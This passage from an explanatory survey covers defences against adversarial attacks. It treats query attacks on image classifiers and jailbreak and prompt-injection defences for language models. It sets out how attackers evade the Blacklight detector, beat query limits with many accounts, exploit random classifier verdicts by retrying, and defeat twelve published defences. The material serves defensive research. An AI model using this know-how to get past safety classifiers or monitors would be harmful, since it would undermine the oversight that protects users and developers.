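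A more basic problem with the fixed version is that an attacker who knows its formulas can recover the true margin from one query, with or without the coin toss. Reports from the lower branch are never above 1.8 and those from the upper branch are never below it, so the attacker can tell which formula to invert. For example, a report of 0.38 must come from the lower branch, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.38)/0.3, or about 4.7. The defence works only while the attacker doesn't know its constants, whereas random pivots remain safe when everything except the draw is public.

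### Gradient confusion

*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) also uses a fixed distortion, but one that depends on the network. For each image, the service computes how its scores would respond to changes in the pixels. It then alters the reported probabilities, without changing the top label, so that their margin appears to fall in a different direction from the true one. An attacker without the weights can't simply undo this, as they could with the dashed line. The same image always gets the same answer, so averaging repeated queries doesn't help the attacker.

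Javeri and colleagues tested all the defences in the same way on CIFAR-10, with 1,000 queries per image. The table shows the success rates of Square Attack and two other attacks.

| Defence | Square Attack | SignHunter | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.0% | 98.0% |
| Noise in the input | 80.5% | 66.5% | 41.5% |
| Noise added to the scores | 64.1% | 38.8% | 47.7% |
| AAA | 43.4% | 32.1% | 38.1% |
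| Random scaling, m from 0.5 to 10 | 47.3% | 21.1% | 25.1% |
| Gradient confusion | 30.7% | 14.5% | 28.1% |

Javeri and colleagues then retested random scaling on a vision transformer with ImageNet images, this time letting Square Attack average ten answers per score. The attack succeeded on 36.2% of images. Against gradient confusion, the success rate was 24.0% with averaging and 30.1% with reversing direction, and they compare the 30.1% with the 36.2%. But the ordinary Square Attack had already reached 33.8% against gradient confusion on the same network, so the real difference between the two defenses is only about two percentage points. Averaging predictably did worse than the ordinary attack against gradient confusion, because nine of every ten queries returned answers the attacker already had.

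The measured change of direction is also modest, averaging 25 to 28 degrees from the true direction over 100 steps on ten CIFAR-10 images. For small random steps, about 15% of comparisons are misleading (the angle divided by 180 degrees). An attacker who followed the apparent direction would still lower the true margin. The defence clearly hampers existing attacks, but this angle alone doesn't explain why, and an attack designed around the distortion might do much better.

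Gradient confusion distorts the scores honest users get more than random scaling does. On ImageNet, the changes to all the class probabilities added up to an average of 0.58 for gradient confusion and 0.33 for random scaling, out of a possible 2. Every answer changed at least a little. The extra computation adds about 15% to the time per query.

### When the service returns only a label

A service can also withhold the scores and return only labels. Dashtbani and colleagues consider label-only attacks a smaller threat because these attacks need thousands of queries, but newer ones need far fewer. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe one, DPAttack, in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*.

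The attack replaces the missing score with a distance. It picks a pattern of brighter and darker pixels and tries different strengths to find the weakest one that changes the label. Then it flips parts of the pattern from brighter to darker or the reverse, and keeps a flip if it lowers the strength needed. The attack succeeds once that strength is within the budget. The starting pattern is a good guess, a blocky pattern based on the image's own mix of coarse and fine detail, and computing it takes no queries.

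On an ordinary ImageNet network, DPAttack fooled 55% of images within 50 queries and 97.5% within 1,000. Random Logit Scaling, the Dashed Line Defense and gradient confusion all leave the label unchanged, so none of them protects against this attack. Input noise can change labels near the boundary between two classes, which forces the attacker to repeat some queries there. Adversarial training helped more, limiting DPAttack to about half of the images within 1,000 queries.

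Liu, Zhang and colleagues also attacked four commercial image-labelling services. With about 20 queries per image, they succeeded on every image they tried at Google Cloud Vision and Imagga, on 90% at Baidu and on 75% at Tencent.

### Limits and charges

Noise works best together with a limit on queries. In the averaging example, a limit of 1,000 queries would allow only two reliable comparisons. Charging for queries has a similar effect. At a tenth of a cent each, the 40,000 queries for 100 comparisons would cost 40 dollars. But 20 label-only queries would cost two cents, so a price that deters averaging may not deter DPAttack at all. The researchers did, however, compare DPAttack with only one other method on the commercial services because the calls were expensive.

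A limit per account also fails if the attacker opens more accounts. Some services could instead look for suspicious queries. A detector called Blacklight, for example, computes fingerprints from overlapping pieces of each image and compares them with those of earlier queries from all users. An attacker who averages scores by repeating the same image would be easy to spot. Computing the noise from the image and a secret key would make such repetition pointless, because the same image would always get the same noise, but an attacker could still average over near copies, which have almost the same true score.

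Small random differences between queries can defeat the detector as well. Blacklight caught five of six older label-only attacks every time and the sixth 95% of the time. When Liu, Zhang and colleagues added random noise to the queries of another attack, DPAttack, Blacklight's detection rate fell from about 77% of images to zero, and the attack succeeded on 43% of images within 100 queries. Flagging looser matches would catch more attackers but also more honest users. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality and Robust Similarity* (2026) points out that such detectors may flag a security camera's queries as an attack because the camera sends one nearly identical image after another.

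## Safety classifiers for language models

Developers put classifiers around chatbots and other language models to stop dangerous requests and answers. Such a classifier usually chooses between "allow" and "block". Researchers call a user's attempt to get past the classifier a jailbreak. They call the attempt a prompt injection if someone else hides instructions in a web page or email that the model reads for the user. The attacker may write any text, with no perturbation budget to limit the changes, so a certificate that covers only small changes is of little use here.

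### Where the classifier sits

The AI company Anthropic first used separate classifiers for the request and the answer. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), this system refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that reads the answer in the context of the request.

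1. While the model writes, a very small classifier called a linear probe checks every exchange, using values the model has already computed internally.
2. If the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a larger classifier, itself a language model, examines it too.
3. The system combines the two scores and blocks the exchange if the result is too high.

This system flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Testers spent over 1,700 hours on it, and none found a method that got fully detailed answers to all eight dangerous test questions.

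Serious failures were also rare per query in earlier tests. Against a two-stage version without probes, testers found five methods that each drew substantially detailed answers to more than five of the eight questions. They made 569,000 queries, or about 114,000 per method. Against the older pair of classifiers, they found 13 such methods in 695,000 queries, or about 53,000 per method. With so few cases, chance could explain much of the difference.

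### Which parts are random

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually drawing each at random from a list of likely candidates. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks less likely ones. The same request can therefore get a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on the next. If a safety classifier is a language model that writes out its verdict, its developers can sample the verdict the same way. A classifier that compares a computed score with a fixed threshold doesn't add this randomness.

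A commercial language model can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, where it should always pick the most likely token. Qualcomm researchers Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) sent 20 harmless prompts ten times each to two Claude models at that setting. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6.

Nobody added this randomness as a defence, but *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) deliberately adds randomness for that purpose, borrowing the idea of randomised smoothing.

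1. Make N copies of the prompt and change a few percent of the characters in each at random.
2. Let the model answer every copy, and have a judge decide which answers are harmful.
3. Take a vote, and return a random answer from the winning side.

The best automated attacks of the time added a string of odd characters to a dangerous request, but small changes to the string could break them. Making more than six copies of the prompt and randomly replacing enough of their characters cut one such attack's success rate from 98% to below 1% on the model Vicuna and from 51% to below 1% on Llama 2.

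If each altered copy gets a harmless answer with probability a, the whole defence returns a harmless answer with probability

Σ (N choose t) · aᵗ · (1 − a)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 to N.

For ten copies and a = 0.8, this is 99.4%. For a = 0.2 it is only 3%, because the vote then favours the attacker. Even at 99.4%, an attacker who submits the same prompt 100 times has a 47% chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

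To calculate a, Robey and colleagues assume that an attack fails whenever at least k characters of the added string change. Their certificate therefore depends on how the attack behaves, whereas Cohen and colleagues' certificate for images holds for any classifier. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) proposes a probabilistic certificate for the same defence. Attacks in ordinary language don't depend on a fragile string. Against one of them, SmoothLLM cut the attack's success rate 29-fold on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4.

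Robey and colleagues also tried an attack designed for SmoothLLM, but it did no better than one that ignored the defence. They optimised the attack against a smooth substitute for the defence because SmoothLLM's random character changes have no usable gradient. Attacks using similar substitutes had made BaRT look much stronger than it was, so this test is weak evidence that SmoothLLM can resist attacks designed for it.

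SmoothLLM needs N answers for every prompt, and the answers get worse. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) calls this trade-off unfavourable and proposes random changes that keep the prompt's meaning. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) instead adds noise to the numbers that represent the words, and points out that most related defences need a second language model, which may itself need protection.

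Changes that keep the meaning of an honest request will probably also keep the meaning of a harmful one. Gao and colleagues found the same difficulty with random changes to images.

### One attempt, any attempt, every attempt

Most published success rates are based on one attempt per request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, compare this with success on at least one of N attempts, which is what matters if one harmful answer is enough. Monteuuis and colleagues apply a much stricter rule, counting an attack only if a judge finds it harmful every time. A prompt that works on half of all independent attempts has a success rate of 50% on one attempt, 99.9% on at least one of ten and 0.1% on all ten.

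The rate for any of N attempts depends on how vulnerability varies between requests. Feng and colleagues give each harmful request its own probability of success per attempt, and assume that these probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. The share of requests that withstand N attempts is then approximately

C · N^(−α),

where C is a constant that depends on α and β. The table uses α = 0.4 and β = 4, values from one of their simulations, and compares the result with a case in which every request has the same average vulnerability.

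| Attempts | All requests equally vulnerable | Vulnerability varies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 40.7% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 73.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 89.4% |

Variation between requests slows the attacker down because some requests hardly ever succeed, like the images that DiffPure labels correctly on nearly every draw. Comparing attacks by their success rate on a single attempt can also be misleading. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate for 1,000 attempts with an average error below two percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

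Their model treats each attempt as a new random draw of the attacker's wording, the language model's answer and the judge's verdict. Making the classifier deterministic removes only the randomness in the verdict. An attacker can still reword the request, just as someone attacking an image classifier can submit near copies of an image.

Monteuuis and colleagues measured how much random verdicts affect attack success rates. They used two versions of Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, to judge the results of four attacks on five models. Requiring ten "harmful" verdicts instead of one lowered the success rates by 12 to 24 percentage points, for example from 96% to 80%. With the judge at temperature zero, the ten verdicts always agreed, so the rates didn't fall.

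The largest effect was on an attack whose all-ten rate was 86% with the judge at temperature zero and 32% at temperature one. (The paper's introduction describes this 54-point effect as an increase, which doesn't fit these figures.) If a service used the same judge as a filter, these would be the shares of attacks it blocked on all ten tries, since each block requires a "harmful" verdict. The exact numbers are uncertain, because the paper mentions a test set of ten prompts in one place and 1,000 in another. But sampling a filter's verdict gives attackers extra chances to get through by retrying, and a low temperature is an easy way to remove most of those chances.

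### Attackers who learn from the answers

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) tests what attackers gain by reacting to earlier answers. In each of 21 scenarios, a language model has a task and a rule to keep, such as not revealing a password, and a program checks whether it broke the rule. Another language model attacks it for up to 15 rounds and sees every answer, while the defending model starts each round with no memory of the last. The defending models have no separate safety classifier. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded in 945 contests.

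| Defending model | First attempt | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Repetition alone doesn't seem to explain the increase. In three of the scenarios, Jain and colleagues compared an attacker who could see its earlier attempts and the answers with one who couldn't. The attacker with this history won 13 of 36 contests. The one without it had 15 attempts in each contest, and all 540 failed. The sample is small, but most of the danger here came from an attacker that adapted to feedback rather than an oblivious one relying on a lucky draw.

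They also replayed 62 winning sequences of inputs, which worked again on the same model 67% of the time and on the other two models 12% of the time. Attacks transfer far less here than between image networks, so choosing a model at random might help more. If a service picked one of the three models at random for each sequence, these attacks would succeed about 30% of the time. That estimate is optimistic for the defender, because each attacker had targeted only one model, whereas Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack on image networks targeted the whole mixture.

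The models also had different weaknesses, which makes a fixed choice for each task attractive. On the password task, Opus lost 30 of 60 contests and Gemini lost 3. On the paper-acceptance task, Opus lost none of 60 and Gemini lost 26. Picking among the three models at random would lose about 22% of the password contests and 15% of the paper contests. Using the best model for each task would lose 5% of the password contests and none of the paper contests, at least until attackers adjusted.

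### Twelve defences, none with a random verdict

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tailored their attacks to each defence and got past most of the defences over 90% of the time.

| Type of defence | Success rate of the new attacks |
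|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markings in the prompt | Over 95% for Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, up to 98% for RPO |
| Further training of the model | 100% for Circuit Breakers and StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Separate filtering classifiers | Over 90% for Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor, 71% for PIGuard |
| Secrets hidden from the attacker | Every case for Data Sentinel, 76% to 95% for MELON |

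More than 500 people also took part in a contest against some of the defences, and together they beat every challenge.

Nasr and colleagues don't describe any of the twelve defences as making fresh random changes to its input or choosing at random among classifiers, so their results are not direct evidence against defences that do. The closest is *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which asks a language model to repeat a random secret key while ignoring the text under inspection, and flags the text if the key is missing from the reply. The key stops an attacker from simply writing the expected reply into the text, but it isn't meant to vary the verdict.

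Spotlighting, which marks outside text so that the model can tell it apart from instructions, can also be random. In *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (2024), Hines, Lopez and colleagues suggest drawing a new marker before every call to the model, so that an attacker who learns one marker can't use it to imitate the system's formatting. Five characters from a set of 20 give 3.2 million possible markers. But Nasr and colleagues probably tested Spotlighting without this randomness, because they used a benchmark called AgentDojo, and *RAISED* (2026), which uses AgentDojo's version of Spotlighting, describes fixed markers. The study by Nasr and colleagues is strong evidence against trusting weak tests, but it gives no evidence either way about random choice.

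### Randomness in deployed systems

Microsoft (2025) states that it uses deliberate randomness, but in marking text rather than in a classifier. One mode of its Spotlighting technique puts a randomised marker before and after untrusted text. Like the secret seed of a hash table, the marker protects against an attacker who needs to know it in advance. It doesn't help if the model follows hostile instructions between intact markers.

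Microsoft also has a classifier, Prompt Shields, which it calls "probabilistic" because it lowers the chance of an attack without stopping every one. Microsoft does not mean that the classifier makes random choices on purpose. It prefers deterministic defences where possible, because they can guarantee that a particular attack fails.

Anthropic's published improvements don't rely on random choice. Cunningham and colleagues attribute them to reading the request and answer together, screening in two stages, and combining a probe with a larger classifier. On suspicious exchanges, the system uses both scores instead of picking one classifier at random. Developers may keep some details of their safeguards private.

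### Making attempts harder to repeat

If the danger comes from repeated attempts, a service can try to limit or record them. Jain and colleagues found that giving the defending model access to earlier rounds reduced the attacker's wins from 31 of 54 contests to 17. When they also told the attacker how to use the continuing conversation, it won 8. This protection ends when the attacker leaves the conversation, so to catch someone who starts again, the service has to connect attempts across conversations and accounts.

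A query limit per account slows attackers less the more accounts they can open. If a serious failure takes 114,000 queries to find, as in Anthropic's test of the two-stage version, one account limited to 100 queries a day would need about three years, but 1,000 accounts would need a little over a day. These estimates are rough because testers learn as they go and their queries aren't independent draws.

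Failed attempts also expose the attacker, because the classifier flags them. Suppose it catches 99% of a certain kind of attempt and the service closes an account after three flags. Each account then has about a 3% chance of getting an attempt through before it is closed, so the attacker needs about 34 accounts on average for one success. Without closures, the attacker would need only one account and about 100 attempts on average.

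Such a rule can also shut out honest users. At a flag rate of 0.05%, someone who exchanges 100 messages a day with the model would be flagged about every 20 days, and would lose the account within two months. The service could count only recent flags, or have a person review the flags before it closes an account. A more accurate classifier makes human review much more practical, since a service with a million exchanges a day would have 500 flags to review at a rate of 0.05%, compared with 3,800 at the earlier rate of 0.38%.

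Microsoft sends Prompt Shields alerts to a system where security teams can connect related incidents. In its instructions for Spotlighting, Microsoft tells customers to either block unsafe content or have a person review it.

Microsoft also tries to limit the harm from a single failure. Its Copilot assistant can draft an email, but the user has to approve and send it. Access controls limit which data the assistant can reach, and fixed rules block known ways of sending data out. These limits work even when the classifier misses an attack, much as introsort's switch to heapsort limits the damage from bad pivots. They suit prompt injections, where the user is the victim and can refuse to approve an action, but they don't help with jailbreaks, where the user wants the harmful answer and has it as soon as the model writes it.
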